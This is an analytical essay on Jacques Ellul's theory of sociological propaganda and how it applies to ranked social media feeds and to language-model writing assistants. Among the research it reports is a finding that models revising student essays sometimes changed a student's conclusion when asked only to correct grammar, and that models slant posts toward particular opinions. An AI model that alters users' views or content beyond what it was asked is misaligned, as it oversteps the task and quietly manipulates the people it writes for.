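# Jacques Ellul's Sociological Propaganda and AI-Driven Mass Persuasion

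## What Ellul meant by sociological and integration propaganda

Sociological propaganda is the spread of a society's way of life and values through ordinary things such as films, advertising, schooling and work, often without anyone planning it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) introduced the term in *Propagandes*, published in 1962 and translated into English as *Propaganda* in 1965. Ellul held that propaganda may consist of true statements, although most people take the word to mean deliberate government lies. He also held that it aims at conduct more than at opinion, and that its most important modern form makes people conform. His theory is relevant to AI because software now selects much of what people read and has begun to write it, while the companies that run it may have no message to spread.

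Ellul taught law and social history in Bordeaux. The Vichy regime had dismissed him from university teaching during the war, and he fought in the Resistance. He had been a target of propaganda and, by his own account, still was when he wrote about it.

### Why a technological society needs propaganda

"Technique" is Ellul's word for any method people choose for its efficiency. This includes methods for managing people, so a personnel department is technique as much as an assembly line is. In a technological society, technique dominates work, government and private life. Propaganda is a technique because propagandists borrow from psychology and sociology, follow tested rules and check their results. It also keeps the rest of the system running. Mechanized work and large organizations strain people, and propaganda, as Ellul saw it, gets them to submit "with good grace."

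Ellul traced the beginnings of propaganda to commerce rather than dictatorship. In *Defining Propaganda*, a chapter of *Technique and Control* (2026), his study of Ellul's sociology, Elwell recounts that by 1910 large companies had combined newspaper advertising with psychological appeals to status and health. States later adopted this combination.

Ellul argued that the modern state cannot do without propaganda. A government cannot ignore the masses, who pay its taxes, fight its wars and expect a say. But it cannot follow their opinion either, because opinion shifts quickly, while an oil policy in the Sahara or the electrification of the Soviet Union takes years and enormous sums. So opinion has to follow the government, in a democracy as much as elsewhere. Industry faces a related difficulty because mass production needs mass consumption, which needs millions of people who agree on what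 the necessities of life are. Individuals also want reasons for the work and sacrifice demanded of them, so in Ellul's account they crave propaganda as much as they suffer it. He did not mean this as approval, and wrote that calling something necessary proves its power, not its excellence.

### Two distinctions that cross

In what Ellul called political propaganda, an identifiable body, such as a government, party or pressure group, deliberately chooses its methods and has fairly precise goals. Sociological propaganda influences people through the social setting itself, and there may be no such body behind it.

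Agitation propaganda rouses people to revolt, war or exceptional effort, while integration propaganda fits them to their society and keeps them there. Agitation propaganda works quickly but soon wears off. It needs little more than a pamphlet or a rumor, and is most effective when it uses hatred. Integration propaganda works slowly and has to be permanent, and Ellul thought it most effective on the comfortable and well informed. His example was the French intellectuals who opposed the war in Algeria. He said they shared their society's myths of Technology, Nation and Progress even though they looked like rebels, and he expected them to conform again easily.

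Elwell's chapter *Types and Functions of Propaganda* treats the distinction between political and sociological propaganda as separate from the one between agitation and integration, and Ellul's own cases support that reading. Readers often confuse the two distinctions, equating political propaganda with agitation and sociological propaganda with integration.

| | Agitation | Integration |
|---|---|---|
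| **Political** | Lenin's campaign against the kulaks, the better-off peasants | Soviet propaganda after 1930; Mao's discussion groups |
| **Sociological** | Revolutionary France in 1793 (see below) | American films, advertising and workplace "human relations" |

The bottom left cell is hard to fill because Ellul never names a "sociological agitation." He does cite France in 1793 as sociological propaganda, quoting the writer Benjamin Constant's remark that the whole nation was one vast propaganda operation, and some pages later he lists the same upheaval under agitation. The nearest case from his own time is a type of American "agitator" who worked for no party, proposed no reform, and used the American Way of Life to stir up hatred of Jews, Black Americans, Communists and foreigners. Ellul could not tell whose interests these men served, and he warned that their influence might "crystalize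 suddenly in unexpected forms." Elwell sees their successors in right-wing talk radio and Fox News but discusses them under political propaganda, which shows that this category is unsettled.

Ellul also distinguishes propaganda by its direction. Vertical propaganda runs from a leader down to a crowd, while horizontal propaganda arises inside small groups of apparent equals, whose discussions lead them to a conclusion someone chose in advance.

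### How a way of life turns into propaganda

Sociological propaganda starts with people who do not intend to make propaganda. An American film producer has ideas he wants to express, but he has also absorbed the American way of life, and he puts it on the screen without noticing, for example in what a home looks like or who counts as a success. Ellul called this the reverse of ordinary propaganda, which uses the mass media to spread an ideology so that the public will accept a political or economic order. In sociological propaganda, the order already exists, and people pick up its ideology by living in it. A person adopts new standards of judgment "as if he had chosen them himself."

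This effect depends on many influences pushing the same way, including advertising, public relations, education, social casework and the *Reader's Digest*, rather than on any single film. Ellul thought these influences worked together in the United States, and he gave a historical reason. At the end of the nineteenth century, the country had to unify immigrants from all over Europe, and it did so through a common way of life. The same uniformity then gave American industry its market. In the France of 1960, he found that the influences pulled in different directions.

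Next, the way of life becomes the standard for good and bad. People who believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are well off in it come to call whatever strengthens it good and whatever disturbs or criticizes it bad. "Un-American," for example, becomes a moral judgment. The influence now goes beyond habit, because people use their way of life to judge those who live differently.

Sociological propaganda then becomes deliberate, and Ellul gives examples from film and business. The Motion Picture Association drew up a code that required American films to promote "the highest types of social life" and to avoid "any ridicule of the law." The National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, had been fighting leftist trends since 1936. It spent half a million dollars promoting its kind of capitalism in 1938, three million in 1945 and five million in 1946. Ellul says this prepared the way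 for the Taft-Hartley Law, the 1947 act that curbed American unions.

Those figures show purpose and scale, but Ellul gives no evidence connecting the money to the law. The example is also hard to classify as sociological propaganda, because a lobby that pays to defeat the left fits his description of political propaganda, which expressly covers pressure groups. The manufacturers do illustrate how one kind shades into the other. They are weaker support for the claim that influence begins as involuntary and later becomes conscious, since he describes no earlier period in which the same businessmen spread the same ideas unknowingly.

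Direct propaganda works easily on people who have already been conditioned for it. If they are used to sorting the world into American and un-American, a campaigner only has to portray his opponent as un-American. Ellul called this preparatory conditioning pre-propaganda, or sub-propaganda, but he insisted that in a stable society sociological propaganda is sufficient by itself.

Sociological propaganda fails in a crisis because slow habituation cannot move masses of people to exceptional action. A government that needs such action has to fall back on a classic propaganda campaign. Sociological propaganda can also work poorly abroad. Ellul reported that American brochures presenting the American Way of Life as the only road to salvation exasperated the French, even while American technical methods won them over.

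### The case against measurement

By 1962 American psychologists had run many experiments on persuasion. In the usual design, as Ellul describes it, researchers split students into groups and recorded their opinions on a question such as race. They gave some groups pamphlets, films and talks and kept another as a control. Then they recorded opinions again, immediately and after an interval. Opinions generally changed little, and the changes soon faded. Many concluded that propaganda has little effect.

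Ellul replied that the experiments had not tested propaganda. The experimenter picks the question, so it is rarely one that people urgently want to settle. A few pamphlets over a few days cannot stand in for years of pressure from every side. The students sit in a laboratory, away from their usual surroundings, with no crowd around them, no organization to join and no way to act on what they have heard. The control group cannot provide a zero point for measurement, because its members have also spent their lives in the society whose influence the researcher wants to isolate. In his preface, Ellul wrote that propaganda stops being propaganda when researchers try it on small groups in small doses.

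Much of this is sound. A null result from two films and a leaflet is weak evidence about the effect of watching films throughout childhood. Ellul was also right that attitudes are a poor proxy for conduct. According to figures he cites, Allied researchers who questioned German prisoners found that 15 percent expressed Nazi convictions, 10 percent leaned that way, 50 percent were indifferent and 25 percent were hostile. He thought the survey missed the important question, which was whether the indifferent half had taken part in massacres, since a man can do that without being able to state a doctrine.

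But Ellul went further and treated apparent failures of propaganda as successes. He wrote that the more such studies showed that prisoners had escaped propaganda, the more they proved that the men were still living as its products. He also counted political indifference under a totalitarian regime as a success of propaganda, along with the Hungarian uprising of 1956. The rebels, he says, were nearly all Communists or at least Socialists, and they rose against Russian troops and particular restrictions, not against Communism. Any one of these readings might be correct, but together they leave almost no outcome that he would have had to call a failure.

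Ellul adds to the difficulty when he declares in the preface that "Ineffective propaganda is no propaganda." If this is a definition, no study could find that propaganda doesn't work. But Ellul does not keep to it, since his appendix lists propaganda that failed, including Goebbels's 1929 campaign against the Young Plan (a schedule for German war reparations) and the psychological preparation for the Suez expedition of 1956. The sentences around the maxim support a kinder reading, that people who use propaganda care only whether it works. This reading makes sense for political propaganda but not for sociological propaganda, because the appendix defines effectiveness as the attainment of the propagandist's aims, and a film producer with no propagandist aims can neither attain them nor fall short. That leaves the appendix's other category, effects that nobody willed. Ellul considered these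 deeper and more important, but the maxim gives no way to tell whether they have occurred.

Ellul did use numbers when they suited him. He notes that the Communist vote fell between 1951 and 1953 in every French *département* that had Americans and propaganda bureaus, but he does not say what happened in the others. He credits a propaganda campaign with halving Japan's birth rate, from 34.3 per thousand in 1947 to 17.2 in 1957, but he mentions no comparison that would separate the campaign's effect from that of other changes in Japan over those ten years. These before-and-after figures have no control, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments he dismissed.

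Ellul proposed no test of his theory, but some of his claims can be tested. He says that propaganda acts on conduct, that it needs years to work, and that its effects fade after it stops. Suppose that a new medium reaches some regions ten years before others, with much the same content everywhere. If conduct in the early regions never becomes more uniform than in the late ones, that would be evidence against the theory, whatever people tell pollsters. It would also be evidence against the theory if behavior stayed just as uniform for a generation after the propaganda stopped, because something else must be keeping it uniform. If educated people who follow the news closely conform less than their neighbors, that would directly contradict him. Ellul also described a suitable method. He thought the best and most precise approach was for trained observers to live inside a group for a long time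 and record what its members do, and his main complaint was that only a state could afford it. For any of these tests to work, the researcher has to say in advance which result would count as failure, which Ellul did not do in the cases of the prisoners and of Hungary.

Ellul's objection to small experiments applies to positive results as well as null ones. Anyone who dismisses a null result because a laboratory is not a society cannot then use a positive one as proof of what happens to a society. A brief experiment that changes minds shows that a particular message can do so under those conditions. Showing whether thousands of such messages add up to a common way of life requires evidence from outside the laboratory.

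### Where propaganda ends and culture begins

Every society passes on a way of life, so if films and schools are propaganda because they do this, the word seems to cover all of culture, along with socialization, the process by which people learn the norms of their group. Ellul had himself rejected one definition of propaganda because it would include teachers, priests and anyone in conversation, and he had refused to say that everything is propaganda. Yet he later writes that in practice he finds no essential difference among information, education, human relations and propaganda. The partial definition he eventually offers, just before his pages on sociological propaganda, refers to methods that "an organized group" employs, but much sociological propaganda has no organized group behind it.

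In *What Is Sociological Propaganda?*, the Russian political scientist Belousov (2018) asks how far propaganda can depart from its classic forms and still be propaganda. He finds Ellul's statements on intention hard to reconcile. Ellul first says that no propagandist uses the method deliberately, then that the influences are unintentional "at least in the first stage," and soon afterward that the people who make propaganda "really" direct them. Belousov resolves this by treating sociological propaganda as a mixture of what propagandists do on purpose and what ordinary people do without meaning to. That is a fair summary of Ellul's examples, but Belousov concedes that nobody can measure precisely where the deliberate part ends and the unintentional part begins.

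Some scholars narrow the concept instead. Edward Corse, who studies British cultural propaganda and whom Belousov discusses, confines sociological propaganda to the country where it arises. People take their way of life for granted at home, but once a body such as the British Council has to manage its display abroad, Corse calls it cultural propaganda. Belousov doubts this distinction because American culture got through the Iron Curtain without such management. He gives the example of rock music in the Soviet Union, which officials treated as an ideological threat and had in effect banned by 1984. Belousov thinks history justified their fear, but the ban shows only that they were afraid, not that the songs changed anyone's loyalties.

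Elwell is broadly sympathetic to Ellul and has a more limited complaint. Ellul writes as if a society with sociological propaganda always tries to impose it on other societies, and Elwell replies that this generalizes on weak evidence from the United States, an unusual case. Elwell's own account shows how easily the concept can be stretched. He counts fairy tales, novels, sports and chambers of commerce among its carriers. He also describes sociological propaganda as techniques that organizations use to make their members conform, which implicitly reintroduces the planner Ellul had removed from the concept.

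Ellul grants that "one hesitates to call all this propaganda" and that readers might find the grouping arbitrary, but he gives three reasons for it. The influences converge on a single conception of society, they lead people to regard those who live differently as wrong, and they leave the public in a state that a direct campaign can exploit. On this account, a film industry or a school system is not propaganda just because it transmits values. The contrast with France is important because it shows that Ellul did not think every modern country with cinemas and schools had reached that condition. Belousov defends the term similarly, arguing that "social communication" would have been enough if Ellul had meant only the passing on of values, but that he meant the imposition of a whole conception of society.

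This answers the charge that the concept covers everything, though it leaves some cases unclear. A remote village with one church and one set of customs also has converging influences and a low opinion of outsiders. Ellul would want to exclude it, because he says that integration propaganda did not exist before the twentieth century and ties it to mass media and the technological society. But he also counts medieval Christianity as sociological propaganda, and by that standard the village would qualify too. The concept is most usable where all of his conditions hold: modern technique carries the influence, its many sources push the same way, and people come to judge one another by the result. Each condition is a matter of degree, and anyone applying the concept has to show that it holds in the case at hand.

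## Social media feeds ranked by recommender systems

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks what each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. A social media feed ranked this way is a natural place to look for Ellul's sociological propaganda, because the posts come from millions of people with no common plan and the company that ranks them may not care about their content.

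### How a feed ranks posts

Ranking starts with a pool of candidate posts. Meta's *Ranking and content*, a description of Facebook's feed, calls this pool the inventory and defines it as everything new that a user could see on opening Facebook. X, formerly Twitter, adds posts from accounts the user does not follow. The software then estimates how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each post. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which reflects how much the company values that reaction, and adds up the results. Posts with higher totals appear nearer the top.

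In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a like had half the weight of a repost, while a reply that the post's author answered had 75 times the weight of a repost, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an analysis by CSMaP, a research center at New York University. X released newer code in January 2026. According to its documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, engineers have removed every hand-written feature, and a model based on Grok, xAI's large language model, now makes the predictions.

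In this example with invented numbers, a recommender system ranks three candidate posts for a user in a small town. The percentages are the predicted chances of each reaction.

| Post | Like (weight 1) | Repost (weight 2) | Reply (weight 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a garden | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.32 |
| New bus timetable | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.21 |
| Complaint that newcomers are ruining the town | 6% | 4% | 5% | 0.64 |

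The complaint ranks first because people argue in the replies. If a reply counted only as much as a like, the garden photo would rank first, with a score of 0.23 to the complaint's 0.19. The company decided that replies are valuable, perhaps simply because someone wanted more conversation, but nobody there has a view about newcomers or chose to promote this grievance. People who post in the town will still notice what gets read, and some of them will write more complaints. The software then learns from the replies to those complaints.

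### What authors take from Ellul

The American critic Alan Jacobs, writing for The New Atlantis, found that Ellul's descriptions of propaganda kept reminding him of social media. He quotes passages about the propagandee, Ellul's word for the person who receives propaganda and, Ellul argues, needs it. In Ellul's account, modern people get more news than they can put in order, much of it about troubles they can do nothing about. Propaganda gives them an explanation in which society's demands make sense and they are in the right. It also gives continuity to lives that the news has broken up into separate days. Ellul therefore doesn't consider the propagandee an innocent victim: "he asks for it; in fact, he almost instigates it." Jacobs recognized this person in the Twitter user who speaks almost entirely in hashtags, which are ready-made signs of who belongs and who doesn't.

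Jacobs hesitated because social media lack the planned purpose of propaganda. He settled on "emergent propaganda," which arises from masses of people with the same training in what to say and think. In a later sketch, *a new theory of propaganda*, he compares online outrage with the Two Minutes Hate in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Orwell's government schedules the hatred, whereas Twitter users show one another the right reactions and exclude anyone who fails to produce them. Jacobs calls this "collective self-soothing" and concludes that Ellul's definition of propaganda, which requires an organized group, will need revising.

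Ellul's theory needs less revising than Jacobs suggests, since its category of sociological propaganda already covers influence without an organizer. Jacobs also says little about ranking. He attributes everything to users, but a recommender system affects which users see an outrage. If Ellul was right that people crave propaganda, a system that predicts engagement could find and feed that craving even if no one at the company had heard of his theory. Clicks are poor evidence of the craving, though, because people also click on unrelated posts, such as garden photos.

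In *Reconceptualizing Propaganda*, the Kharkiv philosophers Popova and Prokopenko (2025) argue that propaganda has moved from persuading people with words to constructing the reality in which they think. Algorithms are central in their account, acting as invisible "rhetors," or public speakers, because they determine what a user can come across. Likes and share counts stand in for evidence, and rewards and nudges train behavior directly. They connect this to Ellul's view that modern propaganda aims at action rather than ideas and works best when nobody recognizes it as propaganda.

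The description of how feeds work is plausible, but some of the paper's examples do not support it. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters, and China's social credit system both had planners with goals, so they are examples of political propaganda. Popova and Prokopenko attribute to Ellul the idea that a single center coordinates seemingly diverse sources, which is nearly the opposite of what he said about American films. They also rely on the "filter bubble," the idea that personalization keeps users from seeing opposing views, but studies of Google's search engine and YouTube have found little evidence of it.

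### What happened when researchers changed the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. In one experiment they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and in others they removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. People given the chronological feed saw different political content and used the platforms less. The results, published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

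However, switching a ranked feed off is a different test from switching it on, and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports both. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had previously been using the ranked feed, which was the default.

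Among the about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed changed none of these attitudes. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other.

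The asymmetry probably arises because users who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, and going back to chronological order does not undo those follows. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues cannot rule out the alternative explanation that people who actively choose a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure.

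Ellul complained that no control group is free of the influence under study. Users of the chronological feed were at least partly free of the influence of ranking, and the effect appeared among them. The study also gives a specific reason, which other researchers can check, why the Meta experiment could have found no effect even if ranking matters.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. The researchers' browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed several antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. After three days with unaltered feeds, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for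 others for seven days, but otherwise kept X's ranking.

According to the study's 2024 preprint, participants' warmth toward the other party rose by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale when they saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.48 degrees when they saw more. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility, which makes the effect sound larger than a change of about two degrees. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were scrolling, but not in the survey afterward. Three quarters of them noticed no effect on their experience of X.

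*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some of the rankings favored "bridging" posts, such as those a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in users' warmth toward the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly.

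Users of the new rankings also reported somewhat fewer positive experiences. They may have missed being told they were right, which would fit Ellul's idea that the propagandee needs propaganda, or they may just have found the substituted posts dull.

### Agitation, integration or competing propagandas

None of these researchers set out to test Ellul's theory. Ranked feeds resemble sociological propaganda in that their influence is diffuse, runs through ordinary life and can arise without anyone choosing a message. But sociological propaganda is supposed to spread a common way of life, and the researchers asked mostly about parties and policies. In Gauthier's data, entertainment accounts gained the most from ranking, rising from 42 to 52 percent of posts. Ellul found sociological propaganda in films and advertising, so he would probably have looked at entertainment first. These studies leave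 open whether users' homes, purchases and ambitions become more alike.

The measured effects look more like agitation. Hostile posts made people angry immediately, but the anger was gone by the final survey, which fits the short life of agitation. However, there was nothing like the revolt or exceptional effort that Ellul associates with agitation. It is also unclear how much ranking by engagement favors hostility. In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

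Peter Fallon (2023) argues in *Propaganda 2.1*, his addendum to Ellul's book, that the medium itself has changed. In Ellul's system, which Fallon calls "propaganda 2.0," a few senders address the many and all the media repeat one another. Fallon thinks the internet replaced this system with "competing propagandas," which expose people to contradictory views and leave them uncertain. He calls this unpredictability entropy, a term from information theory. He considers it dangerous but also sees an opportunity, because people willing to sort through the information can learn things the old system would have kept from them.

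In a ranked feed, many people write the posts, but one company's formula sorts them. Fallon's free flow in all directions, which would leave feeds without the convergence that Ellul's concept requires, therefore describes the internet better than it describes a ranked feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the ranked and chronological feeds of the same Twitter users at the same moments and found influence much more concentrated in the ranked version. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found a similar result in a simulation, where ranking concentrated users' attention on accounts that similar users favored, while a chronological feed spread it more evenly over accounts they already followed.

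Ellul also rejected the idea that rival propagandas cancel out. A boxer who is groggy from a left hook, he wrote, does not recover when a right hook lands. In discussing the partitioning of groups, he argued that more propaganda divides people more. Each group reads its own press and is told repeatedly that it is right, while its criticisms of other groups never reach them. This happens to unions, churches, parties and nations, and it produces what he called "a world of closed minds."

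A feed full of anger at outsiders can still integrate each user into a faction, which is a good reply to the objection that feeds divide people. Jacobs's hate sessions, with their policing of the right reactions, fit this well. But integration propaganda was supposed to secure stable behavior in society as a whole, and a society of hostile factions is not obviously stable. The factions would still have to share a way of life despite their quarrels, as Ellul said of the French intellectuals who opposed the Algerian war. He may be right about that too, but the experiments do not show it.

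The partitioning is also less complete than Ellul described. Among Democrats in Gauthier's study, 9.3 percent of the political posts in the ranked feed were conservative, against 5.4 percent in the chronological feed, which reflected the users' own choice of accounts. For posts by political activists, however, the ranking mainly promoted each user's own side.

### When an owner adjusts the ranking

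Everything so far assumes that the company cares only about engagement. Once an owner changes the ranking to favor a cause, the feed becomes political propaganda in Ellul's sense, even if every post is true and written by users. Outsiders have difficulty telling such a feed from one ranked only for engagement. Gauthier's study took place after Elon Musk had bought the platform, but the rightward tilt it found may not be his doing. Before the purchase, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which drew on an experiment that kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed, had already found that the mainstream right gained more from ranking than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. *Rabble-Rousers* found that Musk's own account got disproportionately more exposure in the ranked feed, but this could result from either a deliberate boost or an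 ordinary prediction that people will react to him.

Published code helps only a little in understanding how these feeds work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that a post's reach depends on feedback between users and software, which the code released in 2023 does not reveal on its own. Announced changes also do not always have the effect they seem to promise. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined several Facebook updates, including one in 2021 that explicitly made political news less visible, and reports effects of under 1 percent on the absolute volume of political posts. That estimate rests on a statistical forecast of what feeds would otherwise have contained, which is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

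Benevolent changes to a ranking also count as propaganda in Ellul's sense. Stray and colleagues tested rankings designed to make people less hostile to one another, in which software quietly selected the posts. Of the cases described here, these come closest to deliberate integration propaganda. Ellul meant the term as a description, so one can accept it and still prefer such a feed to one full of insults.

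The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not use profiling. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to predict someone's interests or behavior. A chronological feed of followed accounts is an obvious way to comply, though a feed ranked by general popularity could also qualify. Choosing such an option can free users from predictions about them and change what they read. On X, news organizations supplied 27 percent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 percent in the ranked one.

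Opting out is less likely to undo what the ranked feed has already done, since switching to chronological order in Gauthier's study changed neither users' attitudes nor the accounts they followed. The law also lets platforms keep the profiled feed as the default, and most users in the study were already on that kind of feed. A person who opts out still reads posts by people competing for attention in everyone else's ranked feed.

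## Generative AI as an everyday source of text and opinion

Large language models, the software behind ChatGPT and most writing assistants, learn from enormous amounts of existing writing and produce new text, whereas recommender systems choose among posts that people have written. People use language models to write emails, essays and work reports, and to answer questions about politics. If Ellul was right about American films, these models could spread a way of seeing the world without anyone planning a campaign.

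### How a way of seeing gets into the text

An employee might ask a chatbot to write an email requesting two weeks' leave. The chatbot's model was first trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In doing so, it learned grammar and what people usually write to a boss, including how deferential to be and which reasons sound acceptable. Americans wrote much of that text, so American office manners are likely to influence the email more than Indian ones.

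The company then trains the model further to give it a preferred manner and values. Human raters or other software score its answers, often against written guidelines, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. Much of the model's politeness and cheerfulness comes from this training. The company chooses the manner but may never notice the assumptions about bosses, and to that extent it resembles Ellul's film producer.

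Finally, the same model writes for a vast number of people. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a billion people use language models each week, most often for help with writing. That figure combines every company's models, and it doesn't show how much of the text people keep. But people who never use a chatbot still read what colleagues and strangers have written with one.

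*Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (2024) connects this uniformity with European colonialism, in which standardizing language helped create the conditions for social control. It suggests that language models encourage new levels of conformity. The comparison is incomplete because colonial governments also had schools, courts and soldiers. Experiments are needed to test whether uniform language can produce conformity without them.

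### Accounts that begin with a propagandist

*An Ellulian analysis of propaganda in the context of generative AI* (Bi, Su and Liu, 2024, *Ethics and Information Technology*) is the most direct published application of Ellul to this technology. Other authors begin their analyses with someone who has a political goal.

In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) coin that word for unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They think it differs from older propaganda because it is produced cheaply, quickly and in huge volumes, and because the sender can tailor it to small audiences or individuals. Like Ellul, they accept that propaganda can be true. For example, a newspaper may have every fact right when it reports crimes by white citizens as "crime" and crimes by immigrants as "immigrant crime".

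This definition excludes the leave-request email both because nobody had a political aim and because the employee wanted the text. It also fits badly with one of the paper's own examples, a report that News Corp Australia was producing 3,000 "local" stories a week with generative AI, since that figure shows the volume of stories but not a political purpose.

The definition gives investigators a clear test. They can look for a sender, a goal and a payment, and hold someone responsible. They can also judge whether a campaign has failed, which is hard to do for an influence that has no aim.

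*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with 72 participants, conducted around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. The participants included people who make AI-generated propaganda and people who try to counter it, among them fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. Many had expected a flood of deepfakes, meaning derogatory fakes that hide the use of AI, but they saw few. Indian creators more often made flattering or comic images that were obviously artificial, partly because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. One consultant had deliberately made a candidate's picture look like a cartoon, and said that people who understood the narrative did not care whether it was real.

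That supports Ellul's view that propaganda doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Daepp and colleagues cite him for the idea that propaganda aims to shape perceptions of people and events. His theory is broader, since he gave conduct priority over perception and allowed for propaganda without an aim.

Their interviews also revealed a practice called "AIPasta," in which a campaign uses AI to reword one message many times so that the posts seem to come from unconnected people. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice identical captions. In Ellul's terms, this is political propaganda disguised as sociological propaganda. A reader who sees a hundred people move toward the same opinion can't easily tell whether a campaign paid for their posts, they all used the same writing assistant, or they simply agree.

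### Similar wording

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indian and 58 American participants to write in English about a favorite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to write an email requesting leave. They gave some participants, chosen at random, autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians and made the Indians' writing more American. Indians who used the suggestions tended to describe their own food and festivals as an outsider would.

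This is close to what Ellul described, since people received an American model of ordinary life through a convenient writing tool, and nobody was promoting it. But the study compared only essays, and an Indian who accepts a suggested sentence about Diwali may celebrate the festival exactly as before.

AI editing also pushes texts in a common direction. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, and had models from three companies revise them using a human expert's comments. The students' own revisions of the same drafts were small and varied, while all three models made larger changes in the same direction, toward impersonal prose and support for self-driving cars. Sometimes a model changed a student's conclusion even when the researchers had asked it only to correct the grammar.

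In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and offered a chatbot to 55 of them. Heavy users were 68.9 percent more likely than the control group to write an essay that took neither side. The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how heavily to use it. The heavy users may therefore have been people who had no firm opinion to begin with, rather than people whose opinions changed because they used the chatbot.

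Some evidence suggests that people keep using language models' wording even when they are not using the models. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work by Yakura and colleagues (2024) showing that people are beginning to speak in patterns typical of language models. This is good evidence that habits of speech are changing, but poor evidence about belief, since two people can pick up the same stock phrases and use them to argue for and against abortion.

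Ellul would have asked what people do, and peer review is one example. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. Detection software had classified 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. They chose about 9,000 papers that had one AI-generated review and one human-written review. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were a full point higher on average, and these reviews focused less on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. So the change in wording came with a change in the standards by which scientists judge one another. Scientists' own standards may not have changed, because a reviewer who has a chatbot write the review may never have applied them. The detection software can also make mistakes, and reviewers who use chatbots this way may be more lenient anyway.

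### From wording to belief

The best evidence that writing help can change opinions comes from studies of AI assistants that researchers deliberately biased. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set to argue that it is good, and others with one set to argue that it is bad. Independent judges found the assistant's opinion in the posts, and it also appeared in the writers' answers to a survey afterward.

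*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The second experiment covered four topics and 1,097 people, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier (PsyPost, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The opinions of participants without the biased assistant did not shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that opinions moved even among people who ignored the suggestions, so reading them may be enough to change a person's opinion.

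These experiments show that an AI assistant can shift users' opinions, at least until the survey at the end of the session. They don't show that ordinary assistants slant text toward particular opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on that question. In the study, nine language models drafted or improved social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's meaning. Software then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Models from different companies mostly shifted the posts in similar directions, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

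Some of these shifts may reflect enthusiasm rather than politics. Google's Gemma 3, the model the researchers describe in most detail, moved posts in favor of every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and no party holds that combination of views. A model made upbeat by training might strengthen lukewarm support and soften criticism whatever the topic. Yet the shifts also correlated moderately (r = 0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, so tone is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

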